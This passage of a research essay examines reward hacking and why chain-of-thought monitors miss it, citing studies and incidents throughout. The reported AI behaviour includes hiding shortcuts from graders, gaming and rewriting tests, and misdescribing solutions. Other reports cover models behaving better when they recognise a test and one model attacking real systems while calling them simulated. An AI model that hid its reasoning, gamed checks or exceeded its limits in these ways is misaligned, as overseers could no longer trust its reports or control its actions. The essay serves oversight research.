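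OpenAI's most encouraging figure is that the tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. If the number of agents on the message board had also fallen a hundredfold, about 12 would have used it instead of 1,200. The true effect could be larger, because agents drew one another in and a small board might never have grown. It could also be too small to prevent the main board, since a single agent started it.

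That result doesn't clearly support either reading. Instructions are easy to add, like a basic control, but they work by changing what the model tries to do. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents came from "a combination" of weak controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. Counting break-ins cannot separate the two causes, because stronger controls and better-behaved models would both reduce the number. Developers would learn more by counting all attempts, including failed ones, because a control stops an attempt from succeeding but does not remove what led the model to make it.

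## How training can hide an error in an AI system's specification

Developers can count a model's attempts to get past its limits only if they can see them, and training can make them harder to see. Training changes an AI model until it scores well on whatever the developers measure, including any errors in the measure. If they measure the signs of a fault, training can remove those signs without fixing the fault. Older kinds of engineering do not have this problem. A bridge designed for the wrong wind load does not change when an inspector looks at it, so a better inspector could still find the error.

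Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the research, describe the error as a gap between two quantities:

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r(x, y)

During training, a grader scores the model's attempts at a task, but the score can differ from an attempt's real quality. Early on, attempts with higher scores usually are better. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of attempts that were rare in the examples used to build the grader, and for these the score stops tracking quality. A grader that developers checked carefully at the start of training can therefore be wrong by the end.

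### Two copies of a model with different rewards

Many developers hope to catch reward hacking by having a monitor read the model's chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether this works when the reward is wrong. For each of three tasks, they trained two copies of the same model on identical prompts. They rewarded one copy for following the instructions and the other for something else.

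- Length: the model had to answer in at most a stated number of words, between 909 and 1,472 depending on the model. The faulty reward paid only for answers over the limit.
- Judging: the model compared two answers that people had liked equally, one from Google's Gemini and one from Anthropic's Claude. It should have scored them equally, but the faulty reward was highest when it gave Gemini 0.9 and Claude 0.1.
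- Coding: the model had to solve a programming problem. The faulty reward paid for solutions that passed at least one of ten tests and failed at least one.

Yan and Hewitt used three openly available models, two from OpenAI and one from NVIDIA, and ran each combination three times. They counted an output as a hack if it did better on the faulty reward than on the true one. For judging, the test was whether the scores were closer to the biased split than to the equal one. The copies trained on the faulty reward hacked at an average rate of 0.87, and the others at 0.05. On the length task, the two rates were 1.00 and 0.

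The monitor was another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It read the instructions, the question and the chain of thought, but not the final answer, and decided whether the model was pursuing the stated task. On average it flagged only 18% of the hacks.

Silence from such a monitor means very little. Suppose an engineer thinks an output is equally likely to be a hack or an honest attempt. Even if the monitor never raises a false alarm, its silence lowers the probability of a hack only from 50% to

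0.82 / (0.82 + 1) ≈ 45%

Yan and Hewitt also scored the monitor by multiplying the share of outputs it flagged from the wrongly trained copies by the share it left alone from the correctly trained ones. A perfect monitor would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17, mainly because it missed so many hacks. Scores varied widely between tasks. On judging, the score was never above 0.04, because the chains of thought rarely mentioned which company's model had written an answer, so reading more of them would not have helped much.

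### Why the reasoning followed the instructions

The models reasoned about the prompt's instructions but produced the output that earned reward. The training method helps explain how their output could differ from their reasoning.

For each question, the algorithm in this study collected eight attempts and compared each one's reward with the group's average. It made the text of above-average attempts more likely, reasoning and answer together, and the text of below-average attempts less likely. Suppose that in all eight attempts at the length task the model plans to stay within the limit, and in one of them the answer overruns by accident. That attempt earns 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average is 1/8. The overlong attempt gets a push of 7/8 and each of the others gets a push of −1/8. For the wording that all eight share, these add up to

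7/8 − 7 × 1/8 = 0

Training makes overlong answers more likely but has no net effect on how likely the model is to plan to stay within the limit. Real attempts are never worded identically, but the example shows why a reward based only on answers can leave compliant reasoning in place. By the end of training, some answers in the length task were three times the limit, while the chains of thought were still mainly about staying within it.

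On the coding task, the monitor could sometimes find the bug because the reasoning included a draft of the solution. In other runs the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which gave the monitor nothing to examine. A more capable monitor helped only where the reasoning contained such a clue. Replacing the older GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.17, but it did not expose any additional hacks on the judging task.

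The reasoning sometimes contained a clue that the monitor missed. Yan and Hewitt took chains of thought from the wrongly trained copies and gave them to the original models, which had never learned to hack. On the length task, these models exceeded the limit between 85% and 93% of the time. The reasoning often listed so many topics that an answer covering them all would be long. The monitor mostly judged the reasoning by its stated aim of keeping the answer short, rather than by how long an answer the plan would produce.

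### How artificial the tasks are

A real grader seldom rewards the exact opposite of the instructions. More often, it scores most attempts as the instructions intend and misjudges a few, so honest attempts also score well and the model has less incentive to hack. The hack rate of 0.87 is therefore weak evidence of how often commercial models hack. The training also ran for no more than 800 steps and adjusted only a small added set of weights.

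Yan and Hewitt checked whether the open contradiction caused the monitor's failure. They repeated the length task without telling the models about any limit, so that a long answer no longer broke an instruction. The monitor's score fell from 0.30 to 0.14 for one model and from 0.31 to 0.05 for another. It rose from 0.34 to 0.51 for the third, which tended to write long lists of topics. So the failure does not depend on a contradiction, although they checked only one of the three tasks.

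Another fair objection is that a program can find overlong answers by counting words, without anyone reading a chain of thought. Yan and Hewitt chose hacks that a program can detect so that they could check the monitor's results. But a developer who knew to count the words would not have rewarded long answers. The monitor matters for faults that nobody has thought to measure, and there is no obvious reason why it would do better on those.

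A more serious limitation is that these hacks take almost no thought. A model can favour Gemini or write too much without planning to. To find a test file, work out what it checks and rewrite it, a model would probably have to write down some of the steps. The study is best read as evidence about biases and habits, which include many of the faults a slightly wrong reward would likely produce.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

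Yan and Hewitt's rewards did not depend on the chain of thought. If a grader does score it, the model can earn a better score by leaving things out. Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the chain of thought, while features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

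If the 26% rise also applied to the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while open ones fell by about a tenth. Most of the fall in vocabulary must therefore have had some other cause, such as the model mentioning a shortcut once instead of several times. A team that tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking had dropped by more than half when it had increased.

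In a comparable run, Google kept the grader from seeing the reasoning, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the silence, though the comparison covers only two runs.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write there. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, can do this better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist. People who used a monitor on that model were relying on an assumption they could not test.

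### Similar accidents at Anthropic and OpenAI

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that the error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed the chain of thought in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of its training. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such exposure for the older Opus 4.

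Redwood Research argues that the larger error would have been cheap to find. If someone had inspected the grader's input in 100 random episodes, the probability of seeing at least one exposed chain of thought would have been

1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.98%

The earlier error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For faults that rare, developers could run an automatic check that alters only the chain of thought and tests whether the score changes. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and setting up a fairly reliable check a couple of weeks. It admits that it is guessing about conditions inside Anthropic, but it suspects that many teams were building training tasks and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all the graders. The warning about the slow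 test pilot at Boeing went unused for a similar reason.

The accidents had limited consequences for Anthropic's safety argument, because its risk report relied little on the chain of thought. A Redwood Research writer also doubts that they are the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He suspects that ordinary training matters more, because the models don't clearly separate their reasoning from their answers, and what they learn about one carries over to the other.

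The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. Soon afterwards, OpenAI disclosed that it had made the same mistake. The company had built a system to detect this kind of exposure automatically, run it on past training and found that some graders had received the chains of thought of recent models. For one of these models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts.

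OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect. The graders' access to the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to their scores, and a standard measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a second model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. The reviewer, who saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused him. The rest comes from effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Imagine that a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the exposed attempts, and that the grader marks it down only then. That would happen in

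0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in the arithmetic.) Training might teach the model to stop mentioning the wish, and no average would move. The reviewer puts the chance that something of this kind happened at around 3%.

In that scenario, a monitor would probably still notice if the model planned something harmful, but the developers would lose earlier evidence that it might be inclined to. They also cannot easily rule the scenario out with more experiments. OpenAI tested how quickly such pressure changes a chain of thought, mostly using more affected samples than its released models had. But those tests covered other properties of the reasoning, and rare admissions may disappear faster.

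### The monitor that believed the model

A chain of thought can also mislead a monitor by what it includes. Anthropic found this when it reassessed the incidents in which Claude models entered real computer systems during hacking exercises. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 had instructions to retrieve a hidden piece of text in a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database.

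The model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that all this was a simulation. Anthropic later tested new monitors that check the chain of thought after the event for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors would have caught the other incidents but missed this one, because they treated the model's claim that nothing was real as true and so flagged no harm.

Anthropic's staff had made the same mistake. On 30 July they reported that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The staff now say they read too much into the model's own statements about its beliefs.

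Two experiments changed the researchers' minds. In the first, they edited the evidence available to Mythos 5 and restarted it from points midway through the incident. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the second, they showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls the fault biased reasoning, meaning that the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

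It is less clear that training caused this fault. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its training records, but they did not become more frequent as training went on, and the company could not identify a single cause. The incident shows that a monitor can misjudge a chain of thought even when nobody has penalised or hidden it. Like the speed sensor on locked wheels, a monitor that relies on the model's description of its surroundings depends on the thing that has failed. Anthropic's filters for hacking, which it had switched off for the exercise, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

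### Learning what the grader wants

A model that learns the task and a model that learns to get high scores from the grader behave the same way wherever the grader is right. Tests scored by the same grader cannot distinguish the two models, just as a test derived from a specification cannot reveal an error in that specification.

Wang and colleagues argue that reward hacking can push a model towards pleasing the grader. They say a model rewarded for harmless-looking shortcuts can learn to treat the grader as separate from the task, and then apply the same strategy to other tasks. They cite evidence that this can lead to worse behaviour, including models hiding their intentions, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

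The survey offers its own hypothesis to explain other researchers' results, so the explanation is possible but not established. If it is right, an error in one grader can affect a model's behaviour on tasks that other graders score correctly. Developers who check only the tasks scored by the faulty grader would miss those effects.

Anthropic found that in one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader and wrote none of this in its scratchpad, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Anthropic says nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of the model.

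### Models that recognise a test

If a model can distinguish testing from use and behaves differently in each, test results stop predicting its behaviour in use. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured how one added sentence changed the rate at which Anthropic's models cheated on a task with a tempting shortcut. The sentence, placed at the start of the prompt, was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts without the sentence and 53% with it. For the newer Fable 5.2, adding the sentence lowered the rate from 34% to 7%.

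Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on a wider set of such traps, compared with about 30% for the next best model. But when peralice gave it an ordinary programming benchmark whose scoring had accidental flaws, it exploited them. It had also misdescribed some of its solutions to the earlier tasks. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 does, and that most of the improvement is on shortcuts a model can recognise as traps.

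This work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome, which would be a more innocent explanation. Still, the result affects how to interpret reports of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The improvement may be real, but anyone relying on it should first ask how easily a model could tell that those tasks were a test.

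Reading a model's chain of thought is not enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without mentioning it.

A test can also become impossible to interpret when a model recognizes it as a test. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. It is therefore unclear from the simulation whether they would stop if the systems were real or continue with the same justification that Mythos 5 gave on the real internet.

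### When monitors have exposed reward hacking

Reading the chain of thought has also worked, sometimes very well. In 2025, OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor the chain of thought of one of its most advanced models during training on programming tasks. The model had to make a set of tests pass, and GPT-4o looked for attempts to subvert them. GPT-4o was very good at detecting these attempts, although it was less capable than the model it monitored, and it did much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. During that run, the model discovered two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training tasks, and OpenAI's staff noticed both.

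This result probably differs from Yan and Hewitt's because the tasks were different. Subverting a set of tests takes several steps, and the model worked them out in writing between actions. OpenAI's monitor could also compare the reasoning with the actions, whereas Yan and Hewitt's had access only to the reasoning. At the start of Google's run, before the penalty had taken effect, the model still mentioned about 89% of its shortcuts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 also wrote openly about what they were doing.

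So a monitor is most likely to catch a hack when the model can't carry it out without writing. Redwood Research draws a similar distinction in its post on Anthropic's accidents. It thinks that penalising the chain of thought mostly changes what a model writes when it could manage without writing, and has less effect on reasoning it needs for a hard task. If that is right, monitors will fail first on simple biases and last on complicated schemes. They will also start to miss more complicated schemes as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

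Keeping graders away from the reasoning helps, but other training settings can matter as well. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, told models about weaknesses in a programming environment and explicitly asked them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway. In one run the reasoning was honest about it, and in another it did not match what the model did. The second run included a common extra term in the training objective, which penalises the model for drifting away from its original behaviour:

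E[ r(x, y) ] − β · D(π_θ, π₀)

D measures how far the trained model π_θ has moved from the original model π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The original model would probably have written reasoning that respected the request, so any other reasoning was penalized. The hack was penalized too, but it earned a reward, while an honest account of it earned none. Two runs are too few to be sure that the penalty was the cause. If it was, a setting meant to keep the model stable can damage its chain of thought even when no grader reads the reasoning.

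## Checks that still work on a trained system

A check on a trained system stays useful only if training has not optimised against it. The quickest way to spoil a check is to put it in the reward, which can happen by accident when a grader sees a model's written reasoning. Developers can also spoil a check slowly, by using it to choose among finished models. Suppose they train ten models, five of which hack their reward, and discard every model that a monitor flags. If the monitor catches four of the five, six models remain and one of them hacks. This reduces the share of models that hack from a half to a sixth. But the developers kept these six because the monitor didn't flag them, so they can't count the absence of a flag again as evidence that the models are safe.

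Wang and colleagues trace the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers therefore need some measures that have never been targets, and they need to know how quickly each one becomes unreliable with use.

### Holding back a test

The simplest such measure is a set of problems that the model never trains on. Suppose a model's score on its visible tests rises from 60% to 90% during training, while its score on 500 hidden problems rises from 60% to 62%. Each hidden score has a standard error of

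√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or about 2 points, so the rise on the hidden problems may be chance. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points, which puts the true improvement somewhere between a loss of 4 points and a gain of 8. Even if it is 8, at least 22 of the 30 points gained on the visible tests did not carry over to new problems.

A gap between visible and hidden test scores does not show how the model earned its extra points on the visible tests. It may have rewritten the tests, memorised their answers or picked up habits that suit only those problems. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how models learn to cheat on programming tasks, warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because the solution may just be wrong. Its monitor counts a solution as cheating only if the code copies values from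 the visible tests or returns fixed answers. A gap is therefore a reason to read the model's solutions.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for coding agents on 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features without adding new requirements. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group some rows, and a hidden test would do both in one query. The agents scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. Larger programs had larger gaps, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Instead of a working compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests.

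Zhao and colleagues go too far in counting the whole gap as reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a weak model may simply be unable to make features work together. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, found larger gaps in the runs that an AI judge had labelled as hacking. But the judge had seen the hidden scores, so the agreement is partly circular. The cause matters much more for deciding whether to trust the agent with the next program than for deciding whether to use this one.

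Hidden problems also don't reveal an error in the grader. If the grader prefers long answers, scores on the training problems and the hidden problems rise together, with no gap between them. To find that error, developers need a different way of scoring that they never use in training. For example, experts could mark a sample of answers without seeing the grader's scores.

### How often a hidden test can be used

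Each time developers look at a hidden score and act on it, some information about the hidden problems leaks into the model. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, worked out how bad this can get in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit answers many times and see a score each time. A cheat can submit random answers to a set of yes-or-no questions, keep the submissions that scored above half, and take a majority vote among them on each question. The error in the final score then grows in proportion to

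√(k / n)

where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. On 500 questions, 20 submissions would lift pure guesswork from 50% to about 54%, and 100 would lift it to about 60%.

In the worst case, 20 looks at the hidden test can mislead by about 4 points, which is twice the gain in the example above. The number of safe looks isn't fixed, because the damage depends on what people do with the scores, and a look that changes no decision does no harm. Blum and Hardt also examined a real competition with 1,785 scored submissions and found little sign of damage, probably because most entrants were trying to solve the problem rather than attack the scoring. Putting the hidden test in the reward is the other extreme, since a single training run could consult it many thousands of times.

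Developers can make a hidden test last longer by revealing less. In Blum and Hardt's method, the organiser announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The worst-case error then depends on the logarithm of k, so even thousands of submissions add limited error. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a program that stands between the analyst and the hidden data. If the visible and hidden results agree, the program reports only that they agree. If they don't, it gives a figure with random noise added. Agreements reveal so little that the program can confirm a huge number of them, and it is mainly disagreements that use up the budget.

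A team with 500 hidden problems could apply both ideas without special software. Someone outside the training team would keep the problems, report only changes of more than about 6 points, and replace the whole set after an agreed number of such reports. This protects the score's accuracy on new problems of the same kind, but it doesn't help if the team chose the wrong kind of problem.

### Working out what the reward pays for

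Developers can examine what a model's training has rewarded instead of how good the model is. They already have the evidence, which is thousands of attempts and the reward each one received. Yan and Hewitt, whose monitor caught only 18% of hacks, used this evidence in a method they call reward description training. The method doesn't require developers to know what is wrong with the reward.

1. Run the training as usual. Every ten steps, collect several attempts at each of 50 set-aside questions, and store them with their rewards.
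2. When the run ends, pick the five questions on which rewards varied most. Show another AI model the answers and rewards, and ask it for eight possible descriptions of what earns a high reward.
3. Give each description to the original, untrained model as part of its instructions. Keep the description that raises the model's reward most.
4. Train the original model again from the start. Half the attempts at each question come with the description and half without it, but the model learns from all of them as if the description had never been there.

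The third step tests the description, because a wrong one would not help a fresh model earn reward. The fourth trains the model to mention the real objective in its reasoning without being prompted. Half the attempts leave out the description because nearly every chain of thought mentions the objective when it is included. If every attempt included the description, good and bad attempts would mention the objective about equally often, and the reward would not reinforce mentioning it.

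For the model that judged pairs of answers, the chosen description was that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini, regardless of response quality", which was the fault Yan and Hewitt had built in. After the second round of training, the monitor caught 85% of hacks on average.

The overall gain was 24 points when measured by whether the monitor flags the particular outputs that hack, and 42 points when measured by whether it can tell a wrongly trained model from a correctly trained one. The two figures differ most on the coding task, where a model that aimed to pass only some tests but failed them all did not count as hacking. The first metric therefore penalized the monitor for correctly identifying the model's intention.

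The method led monitors to flag more of the correctly trained models, especially on the judging task, where a correctly trained model should aim for a tie but sounds as if it is cheating when it writes that it will do so "regardless of response quality." The method brought no gain on either metric for one of the nine combinations of model and task, the larger OpenAI model writing overlong answers, although that model hacked less than half as often. The method makes hacking visible but prevents little of it, since the hack rate across all nine combinations fell only from 87% to 79%.

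The description may be more useful to a developer than the second training run, because anyone who reads that the reward favours Gemini can repair the grader. The description also comes from answers and rewards, so it does not depend on the model's reasoning being candid. However, the method is weak at finding rare faults. Yan and Hewitt's rewards were wrong nearly all the time, but if a grader errs once in a thousand attempts, its errors might not appear in the five questions the method examines. A partial description could even do harm by teaching the model to recite a harmless objective that reassures the monitor.

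### Treating the written reward as evidence

Researchers in robotics asked the same question earlier, when people wrote rewards by hand as short formulas. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. In their example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it in places with grass and dirt. When the robot later encounters lava, which her reward does not mention, it drives straight through.

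Their method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they tested them:

P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the robot's behaviour is in the test environment, judged by the intended reward, and β measures how skilled the designer is. Suppose Alice either dreads lava or doesn't mind it. If the test environment has no lava, the robot's behaviour and V are the same in both cases, so her written reward doesn't help the robot tell which is true. If it started out treating the two as equally likely, it still does, and a cautious robot will then go round any lava it meets later.

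He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use the same uncertainty to choose which situation the designer should examine next. Their program keeps a range of possible intended rewards that fit everything the designer has written so far. It proposes the new situation that should narrow this range most, and the designer revises the reward to handle it. In a simulated driving task, the program proposed one situation that a designer picking the hardest-looking traffic would have passed over, a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current reward made the car crash.

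He and Dragan also tried the method with 14 robotics experts. The rewards the experts wrote with it led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than those written in response to random or crowded situations. In some of the most useful situations the method proposed, the car broke none of the seven rules used for scoring but narrowly missed another car, which the experts disliked.

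A proposed situation is a good check only until the designer tunes the reward to it. The method also needs a simulator that can produce the situations that matter. If no simulated road has ice, the program will never propose an icy one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot can at least be cautious about terrain that its designer never considered.

### Detecting when hacking begins

A developer who knows when a model began to hack its reward can stop the run and return to a saved copy from before that point. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt began this line of work in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), where they trained agents of increasing ability on faulty rewards in simulations such as traffic control. In some cases, the agents' true performance dropped suddenly once their ability passed a threshold, while the measured reward kept rising. In one simulation, self-driving cars blocked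 a slip road, which kept traffic on the motorway moving fast but left the cars trying to join it at a standstill.

Results from less able agents did not predict such drops. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt therefore proposed detecting hacking as an anomaly, by comparing the new agent's choices with those of an older, trusted agent and raising an alarm if they differ too much. The trusted agent is a reference that training can't alter. None of their simple detectors worked well in every simulation, partly because a new agent may also differ from the trusted one by being better.

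To judge a detector, researchers need to know when hacking really began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arranged this by planting a known bias. An AI grader scored answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a second AI judge looked for one irrelevant feature, such as an answer that praised itself. The model's reward was

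reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer had the feature and 0 if it didn't. They dated the onset to the step at which two things had happened: the reward had pulled away from the rubric score, and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

Six of the eight runs led to hacking, which began between step 68 and step 478. It began sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, probably because training then strengthened the feature along with answer quality. Biases that look like quality at first may therefore be the most misleading.

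The detectors had access to the answers and the total rewards, but not the separate rubric scores. Two reasoning monitors, which judged each step on its own, missed three of the six runs, all on medical questions. Giving one monitor the rewards did not help. An AI agent that could search the whole training log found all six. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed at a shortcut, counted how often the shortcut appeared and narrowed down when it had started. The best version's estimate of the start was off by 20 steps on average.

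General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also found all six, although one put an onset about 300 steps too early. Comparing answers over time therefore seems to matter more than the particular tool. A single answer that praises itself looks like a quirk until the habit spreads to most high-scoring answers. The evidence is still thin, because Wang, Hao and colleagues trained one small model with one planted bias at a time. Every run in the comparison also contained a hack, so the comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

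*SimHack* (2026) describes a simulator that forecasts the onset of hacking before training starts. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of sampled attempts hack. In its coding tasks, models that hacked more often at the start did not always reach onset sooner, so seeing no hacking in the first hour of training is weak evidence about the rest of the run.

### Cheap detectors and their weak points

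Reading every attempt with a large AI model is expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a very small model on a laptop to detect hacks in records of agents working at the command line. It caught 83% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of honest attempts. GPT-5.4 caught 71% at the same false alarm rate. These two detection rates come from slightly different sets of records, but the small model's lead was larger when both were tested on the same set. The researchers estimate that the small model costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per record.

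It scores finished attempts and does not look for an onset, but a developer could use it to find one by counting. Suppose each training step produces 1,000 attempts. If all are honest, the detector flags about 50, give or take 7. If 3% of attempts begin to hack, it flags

970 × 0.05 + 30 × 0.83 ≈ 73

which is more than three standard deviations above normal. Most of the 73 alarms are false, so no single one proves much, but the jump in the total is hard to miss. This works only if honest attempts keep triggering the same rate of false alarms as the model changes.

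The detector depends heavily on what agents write about their own work. The probability that it ranks a random hack above a random honest attempt, which would be 0.5 for guessing, fell from 0.95 to 0.62 when the written reasoning was removed. A version trained on actions alone reached only 0.76. When Belenky and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral language, the detector missed 7 of them. In one artificial example, changing a single token, a short piece of text, moved the estimated probability of a hack from 0.3% to 88%. A detector this fragile can be useful for monitoring a training run, but if a developer made it part of the reward, the model would probably learn to evade it quickly.

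Larger models have weak points as detectors too. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined examples from eleven public collections and tested six models as detectors on part of the set. The best reached 0.96 on the same measure. But the four strongest were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on the two collections where agents use tools over many steps, which is closest to the work that now worries developers most. These collections differ from the others in several ways, so the length of the task may not be the cause.

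A detector can also read the model's internal activity instead of its words. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear there before they show in the final output, though this result comes from one benchmark and a few models. Training that rewards only answers doesn't directly target these signals, but it can still change them indirectly. As with every other detector, rewarding the model for keeping the signal low would make the detector unreliable.

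### Measuring outside the test

A product can pass an official test because its designers tuned it to that test. In the best-known engineering case, they also programmed it to detect the test. American regulators measured the exhaust of new cars in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone could not explain the difference.

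The researchers who measured the Volkswagens' emissions on the road were not looking for cheating. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency explained their results. The cars' software used steering, speed, air pressure and running time to detect when a test was under way, and it turned the pollution controls fully on only during tests. The cars would have kept passing the usual laboratory tests, but the road measurements revealed the problem because Volkswagen had not tuned the cars to pass them.

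An AI model can behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody designed it to. To check for this, a developer could take a random sample of the model's real tasks, ask people whether the model did what the user wanted in each one, and compare the failure rate with the rate in tests. If the model takes forbidden shortcuts in 1% of test tasks and 8% of real ones, the tests don't show how it normally behaves. Recognising that a task is real doesn't help the model evade this check, because the developer wants to measure how it behaves on real tasks.

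Checking real tasks may reveal an error only after it has caused harm. Volkswagen had already sold about 11 million cars with the software worldwide. Checking real tasks also raises privacy questions, and it is slower than running a benchmark because nobody has prepared the right answers. Developers can reduce the harm by releasing a model to a small group first, or by replaying old tasks in a copy of the real system. However, a capable model may notice that a replay is a test.

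Measurements outside the test can also become less reliable once people optimize for them. In 2017, the EU began requiring road tests to approve new car models, which gave manufacturers a reason to tune cars for those tests. The rules allow many different routes, so tuning a car for the road is harder than tuning it for a fixed pattern of speeds. Developers who check a sample of a system's real work get similar protection if they don't train on that sample.

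### Repair without training to the test

Volkswagen first responded to the road measurements by recalling its cars in the US in December 2014 to install new software that it said would solve the problem. California's regulator tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that emissions had fallen somewhat but were still well over the limit. If the regulator had repeated only the standard test, the repair would have appeared to work. Volkswagen admitted the deception the following September, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 models.

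Developers can fool themselves in the same way when they train a fault out of a model. Suppose a model deletes failing tests, and the team penalises this until it stops. The model may have learned not to interfere with testing at all, or only not to delete tests, in which case it might edit the program that runs them instead. The team can't find out which it learned by checking again whether it deletes failing tests.

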